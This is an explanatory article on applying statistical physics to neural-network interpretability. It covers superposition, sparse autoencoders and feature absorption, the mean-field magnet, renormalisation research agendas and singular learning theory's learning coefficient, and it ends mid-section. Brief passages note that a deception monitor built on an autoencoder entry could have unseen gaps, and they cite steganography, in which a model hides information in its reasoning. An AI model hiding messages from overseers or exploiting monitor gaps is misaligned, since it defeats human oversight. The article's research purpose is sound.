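# Statistical physics and the interpretability of neural networks

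## Neural networks, interpretability and the physics of many parts

Statistical physics derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the behaviour of its parts. Nobody can track each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in a glass of water, but a few bulk quantities, such as temperature, are enough to predict when the water will freeze. An artificial neural network also has very many simple parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to infer from any one of them. The two subjects have a long common history. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and the energy function of Hopfield's network has the same mathematical form as that of a disordered magnet. More recently, several research groups have applied the methods of statistical physics to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs.

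### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The common feedforward kind arranges its units, or neurons, in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers a from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to every entry, giving φ(Wa + b). A popular choice for φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of W and b are the weights, and the numbers that the layers compute from a particular input are the activations. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. The example network in Hohm's *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) has three inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs, and therefore 26 weights, while large language models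 have billions.

Training starts from random weights and a set of examples, each an input with its desired output. The loss measures how much the network's outputs differ from the desired ones, for instance by the average squared error over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In practice each step uses a small random subset of the examples, which makes the steps noisy, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Language models are trained in the same way. Their input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), their output is a probability for each possible next token, and the loss is large when the true next token had a low probability.

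### Features, circuits and superposition

This procedure produces weights that work, but no explanation of how they work. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find one by reverse engineering the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the job as splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Neurons are the obvious choice of parts but a poor one, because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

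Researchers therefore look for features. A feature can mean a property of the input that a network represents internally (this text is in French, this line curves left) or the internal variable that represents it. A sharper definition has been hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", or only properties that humans understand, which would exclude any that a protein-folding network represents but chemists have not yet discovered. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfactory formal definition. They suggested looking for better foundations in theories of why networks generalise,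 though none of those theories had yet produced objects that interpretability researchers could easily use.

Most work assumes that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. If feature i has direction W_i and is present with strength x_i, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . A layer with n neurons can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, so the features interfere somewhat with one another. A neuron that lies partly along the directions of several unrelated features will then respond to all of them.

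Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in networks small enough to check. Their network compresses a list of features x into fewer hidden dimensions and reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. They trained it with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

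Five features can share two dimensions with little error if each is usually absent. Suppose their directions have unit length and form a regular pentagon. When one feature is active with strength 1, it reads out as 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and adding a constant b of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings. This also shrinks the active feature to 0.69, but longer vectors can compensate. If the two features on either side of a third are active together, the third reads 0.62, twice the threshold, although it is absent. Rare features seldom collide like this, so the damage stays small. Without the ReLU, the network cannot filter the crosstalk and keeps only as many features as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues themselves considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to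 real networks.

A circuit is a set of network components that carries out an identified task by passing quantities to one another, and features are the variables in this computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formally defines a circuit as a causal subgraph, a part of the network's chain of cause and effect that a researcher can test by interfering with it. For example, researchers trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) on modular addition and found that it does its sums with a Fourier transform. Circuits for messier tasks are less well established. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a network's average performance on a task and still approximate it badly on individual examples.

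This work often uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a labelled concept from a network's activations. If a linear probe succeeds, some direction in the activations carries information about the concept, but the network may not use that direction.

To test whether a network uses a component, researchers can ablate it, which means deleting its activation and observing how the output changes. Patching is a gentler variant that replaces the activation with one from another input. For example, copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" shows which components change the answer from Paris to Rome.

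A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to undo superposition. It is a separate two-layer network that learns to rewrite the original network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that the dictionary's entries are the features.

That hope has only partly come true. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 test that replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. This raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. As of July 2026, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), SAEs do find interpretable features, but they can scatter one concept over several entries or merge several concepts into one, and they lag well behind dictionaries built with labelled data for controlling a model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) add in *A Toy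 Model of Interference Weights* that when features overlap, the weights between them mix real connections with accidental ones, which makes it harder to explain a model in general rather than on a single example.

The SAE is nevertheless a precedent for the physicists, since it grew out of the toy model of superposition. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), which argues for a physics-inspired programme, presents that history as a case study of how a well-posed idea about a tiny network can lead to a tool for large ones.

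### Energy, entropy and the Gibbs distribution

Physicists usually introduce their vocabulary with a magnet made of N atoms, each with a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). A microstate specifies every spin, while a macrostate specifies only some bulk quantity, here the magnetisation m, the average of the spins. With 100 spins there are 2¹⁰⁰ microstates, of which exactly one has m = 1 and about 10²⁹ have m = 0. The entropy of a macrostate is the logarithm of the number of microstates in it.

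Since nobody knows the microstate of a real magnet, physicists work with an ensemble, a probability distribution over all the microstates. For a system in equilibrium at temperature T it is the Gibbs distribution:

P(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−E(x)/T).

Here E(x) is the energy of microstate x, T is the temperature in units of energy, and the sum runs over all microstates. The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At very high temperature the exponents are all close to zero, so every microstate is about equally likely. As T falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the states of lowest energy.

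The free energy is F = −T ln Z. The entropy of the whole distribution is S = −Σ P ln P, and substituting ln P = −E/T − ln Z gives F = U − TS, where U is the average energy and T is the temperature. Restricting the sum in Z to a single macrostate gives the free energy of that macrostate, and the macrostate with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

Suppose macrostate A consists of one microstate with energy 0, and macrostate B of 100 microstates with energy 3 each. At T = 1, A has Boltzmann weight 1 and B has Boltzmann weight 100e⁻³, about 5, so the system is usually in B despite its higher energy. At T = 0.5, B's Boltzmann weight drops to 100e⁻⁶, about 0.25, while A's is still 1, so the system is usually in A. The same tradeoff can arise in a neural network, between a rare setting of the weights with very low loss and a slightly worse solution that a great many settings share. The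 learning coefficient, from the theory of ensembles of weights, is a way to measure the advantage a solution gets from being shared by many settings.

### Phase transitions and the infinite limit

Changing the temperature moved the toy system from B to A gradually. In large systems such a change can be abrupt, and it is then called a phase transition. An order parameter, such as m for a magnet, is a single measured quantity whose value shows which phase the system is in. At a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. At a continuous transition it moves away from zero without a jump, starting at a definite temperature.

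Strictly speaking, neither can happen in a finite system, as Kadanoff (2009) argues in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. In a finite magnet, Z is a sum of finitely many exponentials. Each one is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so Z and its logarithm also vary smoothly. The free energy therefore has no jump or kink, which only an infinite sum can produce. Water still freezes because, with 10²⁵ molecules, the change is so steep that nobody could tell it from a true discontinuity.

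Neural networks are finite, and most of those in experiments on this subject are small, so a sudden change in one network is weak evidence of a phase transition on its own. Stronger evidence is a change that keeps getting steeper as the system grows. To test for this, researchers must specify which size they are increasing, such as the number of neurons or training examples.

### The mean-field magnet

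In the Ising model, the standard simple model of a magnet, each spin interacts with its nearest neighbours. Nobody has solved the three-dimensional case exactly. Mean-field theory makes the problem easy by letting each spin respond to the average of all the others. Deger and Flindt (2020), in *Lee-Yang theory of the Curie-Weiss model and its rare fluctuations*, describe the resulting model. Without an outside magnetic field, its energy per spin is −Jm²/2, where m is the average spin and the constant J > 0 measures how strongly spins favour alignment.

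The energy depends on the microstate only through m, so it remains to count the microstates for each m. For large N the logarithm of that count, per spin, is

s(m) = −[(1+m)/2] ln[(1+m)/2] − [(1−m)/2] ln[(1−m)/2].

This is largest at m = 0, where it equals ln 2, and falls to zero at m = ±1. The free energy per spin is then

f(m) = −Jm²/2 − T s(m),

and the probability of a given magnetisation is proportional to exp(−N f(m)/T). Energy pulls towards m = ±1 and entropy towards m = 0. Setting the derivative of f to zero gives Jm = (T/2) ln[(1+m)/(1−m)], which rearranges to

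m = tanh(Jm/T).

The value m = 0 always satisfies this equation. The curvature of f there is T − J, so m = 0 is a local minimum when T > J and a local maximum when T < J.

At T = 1.2J, the right-hand side is less than m/1.2 for any positive m, because tanh x is less than x when x is positive, so it cannot equal m. By symmetry, no negative m is a solution either, which leaves only m = 0 and no magnetisation. At T = 0.8J, the equation becomes m = tanh(1.25m). Starting from a guess of 0.5 and feeding each answer back in gives 0.55, 0.60, 0.64, 0.66 and so on, up to 0.71. By symmetry, −0.71 is also a solution. The free energy per spin is −0.583J at these two solutions and −0.555J at m = 0, so the magnet has a spontaneous magnetisation of about 0.71 in one direction or the other.

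The factor exp(−Nf/T) multiplies the gap of 0.028J by N in the exponent, so a smooth preference for m = 0.71 over m = 0 becomes a phase as N grows. With 100 spins, the factor is about 36 times as large at m = 0.71 as at m = 0, and with 1,000 spins it is more than 10¹⁵ times as large.

The transition at T = J is continuous. Just below it m is small (about 0.17 at T = 0.99J), and it grows steadily as the temperature falls. The magnet also has a first-order transition, driven by an outside field h. The field adds a term −hm to f, which makes one of the two valleys lower than the other. At T = 0.8J, as h passes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the lower valley switches sides and m jumps from −0.71 to +0.71. The lecture notes *Statistical Physics* (2013) add that when the field shrinks to zero, the remaining magnetisation keeps the field's sign, which gives the magnet a kind of memory.

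Mean-field theory is exact for this model because every spin interacts with every other. For other magnets it is an approximation, and *Curie-Weiss magnet* (2013) explains that it improves with the number of neighbours each spin has. With few neighbours it can be wrong. Hohm solves a chain of spins with two neighbours each and finds no transition at any temperature above zero, although the mean-field formula predicts one. In neural networks, the approximation works best for wide layers, where each neuron receives input from thousands of others. Where averaging everything at once fails, physicists turned to renormalisation, which coarse-grains a system step by step.

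### Matching the two vocabularies

In a spin glass, the disordered magnet behind Hopfield's network, every pair of spins has its own coupling J_ij, which takes a random value and stays fixed while the spins fluctuate. Physicists call this frozen randomness disorder. A training set plays the same role in learning, since it is a random sample of examples that stays fixed while the weights vary, and the loss depends on both.

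How exact the other matches are depends on where the weights come from. A researcher can define an ensemble of weight settings θ by making P(θ) proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), optionally multiplied by a prior over the weights, where L is the loss. The loss is then the energy by definition, and the mathematics of the Gibbs distribution applies in full. Bayesian statistics uses a distribution of this form. Ordinary training need not settle into a Gibbs distribution, because the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others and varies across weight space, as Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. In the table, "exact" means exact for an ensemble defined through the loss.

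| Physical term | Network term | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|
| Microstate | One setting of all the weights | Exact |
| Energy | Loss | Exact for the ensemble; an analogy for ordinary training |
| Disorder | Training set | Exact, if the examples are random draws |
| Free energy of a macrostate | −T times the log of the total probability weight of a region of weight space | Exact |
| Temperature | Noise in the gradient steps | Analogy |
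| Order parameter | A measured summary, such as how well the weights line up with a feature | Analogy, until it separates two phases |
| Phase transition | Sudden change as training proceeds or data grow | Analogy, unless the change sharpens without limit as the system grows |

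## What the programme aims to explain, and who pursues it

Physical vocabulary is useful to interpretability only if it helps with questions that the field's own tools have left open. Explaining a network first requires deciding what its parts are. For example, "Albert Einstein" could be a single feature or a combination of "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Researchers also want to know when and why a feature formed during training, and whether a second run from different random weights would have produced it too. Nobody can read an explanation that mentions every weight, so they must leave out some details and determine how inaccurate the omissions could make the explanation.

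The physicists propose a tool for each of these questions, including kernels, renormalisation and separation of scales. A kernel is a function that measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are independent patterns over the inputs, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much it contributes to the kernel. Renormalisation sorts features into relevant ones, whose influence grows as the description gets coarser, and irrelevant ones, whose influence shrinks. Separation of scales means that fine details can vary without changing the coarse behaviour by more than a stated amount.

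| Question | Proposed tool | What an answer would look like |
|---|---|---|
| What is the right unit of analysis? | Eigenfunctions of a kernel, or the features that survive coarse-graining | A list of features for each level of detail, derived from the network and not from the settings of the tool |
| When and why does a structure form in training? | Free energy, order parameters and the learning coefficient | A prediction of how much data or training a circuit needs before it appears |
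| Why do different runs learn similar or different features? | An ensemble of weight settings or training runs | The probability that a run produces a given feature, and the conditions that change it |
| Which details may an explanation drop? | Renormalisation | A ranking of features by their influence on a chosen output, with a cutoff |
| What can anyone guarantee about the dropped details? | Separation of scales | A proof that changes to them move the chosen output by at most ε |

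The last column lists goals, not results. It refers to a "chosen output" because a feature that matters for spelling may have no bearing on whether a model gives dangerous advice. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* therefore defines relevance only relative to a particular output and a tolerated error.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) already offer their dictionary entries as an answer to the question about parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not divide any further). SAEs have done badly on all three criteria.

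Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs trained on the same data learn the same features. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary has an encoder direction, which detects the feature, and a decoder direction, which writes it into the reconstruction. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

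On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries each, trained with different seeds, shared 42% of their entries. On Llama 3 8B, a model fifty times larger, dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the dictionary from the other seed responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

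The exact percentages depend on how the SAEs are built and trained. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs of an older design, which penalise the sum of the entries' activations, overlapped more than the newer TopK design, which allows a fixed number of entries to be active. Earlier studies of the older design, with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2, had found an overlap above 90%.

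*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes the instability look less arbitrary. It reports that unstable entries rarely reappear under a new seed, but that the low-dimensional subspace they span together does. The seeds seem to differ roughly as two choices of axes for the same plane do. Good performance, however, is poor evidence that a dictionary is reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, training on 50 million tokens brought the reconstructions very close to the reference, yet only 29% of the entries matched it strictly. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were only modestly worse, but just 2% of the entries matched. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries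 converge as the data grow, but the proof has to assume that the best possible dictionary is unique, which is itself in doubt.

These comparisons show that the SAE's list of parts is not unique, but a better tool might still find one that is. The stable subspaces suggest that some natural units are larger than a single direction. Because all these comparisons hold the network fixed, they don't test whether two separately trained networks learn the same features, although Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models.

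### Larger dictionaries split, combine and absorb

A larger dictionary does not solve the problem. It often splits an entry into finer ones, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry", but it can also add information that the smaller dictionary missed entirely. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries for GPT-2 Small and found that 657 entries in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding entries of this kind to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions.

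Leask and colleagues tested whether entries are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each original direction. It split the entry for "Albert Einstein" into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original out of five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The pieces explained 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the decomposition is partial, and nobody has shown that the pieces themselves are atomic.

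A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn combinations of features because its training rewards using few dictionary entries at a time. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each input then activates two. With nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", each input activates only one. An SAE with room for nine will tend to learn the combinations, although colour and shape are the simpler units.

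A worse problem can occur when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies a word that starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that an SAE can then merge the general feature ("starts with S") into the specific one ("short"), so that the general feature no longer appears separately. They call this feature absorption.

Let the general feature have direction u and the specific one direction v, perpendicular and both of length 1. An input with both features has activation u + v. A dictionary with entries u and v reproduces it perfectly by activating both at strength 1. The older SAE design penalises the sum of the strengths, which is 2 here. A dictionary with entries u and (u + v)/√2 also reproduces the activation perfectly, but it uses only the second entry, at strength √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. This dictionary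 does not need a separate entry for v, because v never occurs without u, but its entry for u must be inactive whenever v is present.

Chanin and colleagues set up this situation with four artificial features. The general one appeared in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always with the general one. Absorption lowers the average penalty for the pair from 0.30 to 0.27, and the trained SAE did absorb the general feature. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

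The same thing happens in language models. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, an entry seemed to represent "starts with S" and identified such words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). But it did not fire on "short". Another entry, specific to that word, carried the missing information. Ablating this second entry strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, and the effect vanished if Chanin and colleagues first removed the entry's component along the "starts with S" direction. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. A monitor that relied on an entry for deception could have similar gaps, and examples on which the entry fires would not reveal them.

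*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that, in the limiting case where two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Part of the physics programme is to look for such assumptions in the network's training, its weights or the structure of its data. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* suggests that feature splitting resembles a change of resolution, as when a coarse "scientist" feature separates into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The evidence from Leask and colleagues only partly fits this comparison, because a finer resolution should divide features, whereas larger dictionaries also combine them and add new ones. The paper that makes this comparison also predicts that the natural scale will probably be more complicated than dictionary size.

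### From Hopfield to learning mechanics

Physicists had been studying neural networks for decades before anyone trained an SAE. In Hopfield's network of 1982, N neurons take the values ±1, and the connections between them store a set of patterns. Let m_μ be the overlap between the current state and pattern μ, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 when every neuron is flipped. Apart from a constant, the energy per neuron is −½ Σ m_μ², which is the mean-field magnet's energy with J = 1, summed over the patterns. When the network starts from a damaged version of a pattern, it lowers its energy step by step and usually restores the pattern. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the theory of spin glasses to calculate that this memory fails once the number of random patterns exceeds about 0.14N.

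Hopfield's ensemble consists of states of the neurons, with the connections fixed. In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner instead fixed the patterns and let the connection weights vary, and asked what fraction of all weight settings gives the right answer on every pattern. For a single neuron with N inputs and randomly labelled patterns, that fraction shrinks to zero as the number of patterns approaches 2N. The ensembles of weights in current research derive from this calculation.

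Both results concern a typical random set of patterns, and neither describes what a network represents internally. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, credit this tradition with producing satisfying theories of the average behaviour of simple models. Theorists then had something new to explain in deep networks, which learn structured internal representations and show similar regularities across many tasks.

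Several groups now pursue that explanation. Timaeus, a non-profit founded in 2023, studies ensembles of weights with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. University physicists such as Zohar Ringel and Moritz Helias work on solvable models of wide networks. In 2025 PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, published a research agenda for renormalisation. Its goal was to find features that need not be single directions and that make better causal parts than the entries of an SAE. Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira developed the agenda and also co-wrote the scale-aware paper of February 2026, which has twelve authors. Six of the twelve, including these three, were affiliated with Principles of Intelligence,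 and the rest with universities and research institutes in Europe and Canada.

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a broader theory. During training, gradients move a network through the space of its weights, much as forces move an object through space in mechanics. Researchers studying networks have a great advantage over most physicists, since they can record every weight, activation and gradient and know the exact rule that updates the weights. The difficulty is that the network, the data and the training rule interact in complex, nonlinear ways. As evidence that a theory is possible, Simon and colleagues point to solvable models, useful infinite limits, simple empirical laws, hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) whose effects theorists can isolate, and behaviour that recurs across different systems.

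Simon and colleagues also propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. Learning mechanics would supply general laws of training and representation, and interpretability would study the particular mechanisms inside particular networks. This is more modest than deriving a network's features from physical principles. Biologists likewise rely on thermodynamics without expecting it to predict an animal's anatomy. They want a theory of coarse, aggregate quantities, and they expect it to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Many of the best-understood circuits, such as the one for modular addition, come from small networks of this kind, so the two fields may have trouble finding systems on which both work well.

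### From a toy model to a tool

Researchers in the renormalisation branch have a more direct route in mind, modelled on the path from the toy model of superposition to the SAE. Elhage and colleagues drew on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components, provided that most of the components are zero. The same field had a method for finding unknown components, called dictionary learning. The SAE applies this method to the activations of language models.

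Researchers then adopted SAEs because SAEs compressed activations more efficiently than principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main directions in data, and because people could interpret many of the resulting entries. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, the field went from a toy model to a mainstream tool in less than a year. The paper proposes to follow the same path with a toy model of renormalisation and a general tool built on that model.

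The precedent is encouraging about speed, but it also shows how a toy model's assumptions can end up in the tool. In the basic model of superposition, features are linear, sparse and independent. Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovers independent features perfectly but fails when features form a hierarchy, as many concepts in language do. The scale-aware paper therefore proposes toy models that learn from artificial data with a known hierarchy. This addresses one known weakness, but real data may have some other structure that the new toy models also lack.

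### Average cases and worst cases

Researchers in the branches agree that a good theory should ignore most details, but they disagree about what kind of result it should provide. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. The scale-aware paper favours worst-case bounds. Its ideal result would guarantee that, given a coarse description of the network, no change confined to the irrelevant features can alter a chosen output by more than ε, even if the change is improbable and potentially catastrophic.

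A small example shows how much these aims can differ. Suppose an output depends on two features as X = a₁ + 10a₂, where a₁ typically varies by about 1 and a₂ by about 0.01. Dropping a₂ usually changes X by about 0.1, so the approximation is good enough for most purposes. But an unusual input with a₂ = 0.5 shifts X by 5. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on how large a₂ can become, which an average over ordinary inputs can't provide.

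In AI safety, the unusual input may be the one that matters. One worry that the scale-aware paper cites is steganography, in which a model hides information in apparently random words of its written reasoning. An average-case theory could reasonably treat those words as noise. The practical argument for such a theory is that it can make predictions that experiments can check now, while bounds that cover every possible input to a large network are hard to prove.

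In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. The scale-aware paper presents a probabilistic bound as the realistic goal and warns that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in real systems. Simon and colleagues say that a mature theory should provide, among other things, rigorous foundations for AI safety. Some interpretability researchers have stopped looking for canonical features and now judge their tools by practical usefulness. The disagreement still affects which experiments count as a test. Researchers can check an average-case theory by comparing its predictions with measurements on typical inputs, but to check a claimed guarantee they have to search for an input that breaks it.

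## The case for studying ensembles of weights and their free energy

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the outputs. Trained networks have many such freedoms, some exact and some approximate.

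Singular learning theory studies these freedoms. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a statistical model as regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the predictions change as the weights change, so the second condition rules out directions in which nothing changes. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. The number of parameters, the classical measure of a model's complexity, works only for regular models.

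Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and their colleagues, many of them at Timaeus, apply Watanabe's theory to interpretability. They hold that a network is best understood through the ensemble of all weight settings that do nearly the same thing. The weights from any one training run are partly accidental, so an explanation based on them may describe accidents that the ensemble would average over. Watanabe proved that, for an ideal Bayesian learner, the geometry of this ensemble helps determine which solution the learner favors as data accumulate. Measuring the ensemble also doesn't require guessing in advance which features or circuits the network contains.

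### How fast the volume shrinks

Let w\* be a setting of the weights at a local minimum of the loss L, here the average loss over the whole data distribution. Choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume usually follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and c is a constant. In some cases the volume has an extra factor of (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity.

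With a single weight w and loss w², the settings within tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε. Their total length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the two lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. At ε = 0.00000001, they are 0.0002 and 0.02, so the interval for the flatter loss has gone from ten times as long as the other to a hundred times as long.

Two weights can also share a single constraint. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the low-loss settings form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width is √(2ε), and its area within any fixed region is proportional to ε^(1/2). The coefficient is therefore 1/2, although the model has two weights.

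When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions to the LLC, λ, add. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If the loss is quadratic in each of the d weights, λ = d/2, and each unused weight lowers it by 1/2. So 2λ is a kind of effective parameter count. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region when a small loss tolerance ε is halved.

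The LLC does not depend on how steep a valley is. At every tolerance, the range of allowed w is a tenth as wide for the loss 100w² as for w², but the exponent is 1/2 for both. The LLC also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Measures based on curvature lack this property, and rescaling a ReLU neuron can change them.

A low LLC means that a solution is simple for a particular network to implement, even if the function itself is complicated. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 for f₁ but only 1/16 for f₂, which is much more complicated. They accept the critic Joar Skalse's point that a bias towards low LLC cannot by itself explain why networks tend to learn simple functions. They suspect that real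 networks may behave better than this contrived example, because their weights act more like a program than like a setting that mixes two fixed programs.

### From volume to free energy

The ensemble in question is the tempered posterior,

P(w) = φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)) / Z,

where n is the number of training examples, L_n is the average loss on them, φ is a prior over the weights, and β is an inverse temperature. It is a Gibbs distribution with energy nL_n and temperature 1/β, weighted by the prior. With β = 1, and a loss equal to minus the log of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

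At β = 1, a region of weight space around w\* has a free energy F = −log Z, just as a macrostate of the magnet does. Here Z = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw, integrated over the region. The lower F is, the more probable the region.

An outline of the derivation needs only the volume law. Ignore the difference between L_n and L, and treat the prior as constant over the region. Then sort the weight settings by their excess loss ε. Since V(ε) grows as ε^λ, the volume with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) dε. The integral becomes

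Z ∝ exp(−nL(w\*)) ∫ ε^(λ−1) exp(−nε) dε.

Substituting t = nε takes a factor of n^(−λ) out of the integral and leaves a constant behind. In effect, only settings with an excess loss of around 1/n or less count, and their volume is about n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n + constant.

Under certain technical conditions, Watanabe's full theorem accounts for the random difference between L_n and L. It replaces L with L_n(w\*) and adds a term, −(m − 1) log log n, which grows very slowly. The first term is the energy, and the second is an entropy term that penalizes solutions that occupy little volume.

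### A switch between two solutions

The energy grows in proportion to n, while the entropy cost grows only with its logarithm. A complicated solution with a lower loss can therefore overtake a simple one as the data increase. Suppose the simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and the complicated one has L = 0.09 and λ = 40. Leaving out the constants, their free energies are:

| Examples | Simple solution | Complicated solution |
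|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,268 |
| 31,000 | 3,203 | 3,204 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,461 |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 30 log n, near n = 31,000. The switch is quick because the probability of a solution is proportional to exp(−F). With 30,500 examples, the simple solution is about 120 times as probable as the complicated one. With 31,500, the complicated one is about 70 times as probable as the simple one. Each unit of difference between the constants would move the switch by only about 110 examples.

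This is the school's proposed explanation of why a structure forms when it does. A circuit that lowers the loss occupies a smaller volume of weight space, so it should appear once there are enough data for the lower loss to outweigh the smaller volume. But the theorem covers Bayesian learners given more and more examples, so its application to one network trained by gradient descent is a hypothesis.

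### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians have calculated exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model. For other models, Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient λ by sampling weights near w\* and measuring how much the loss rises.

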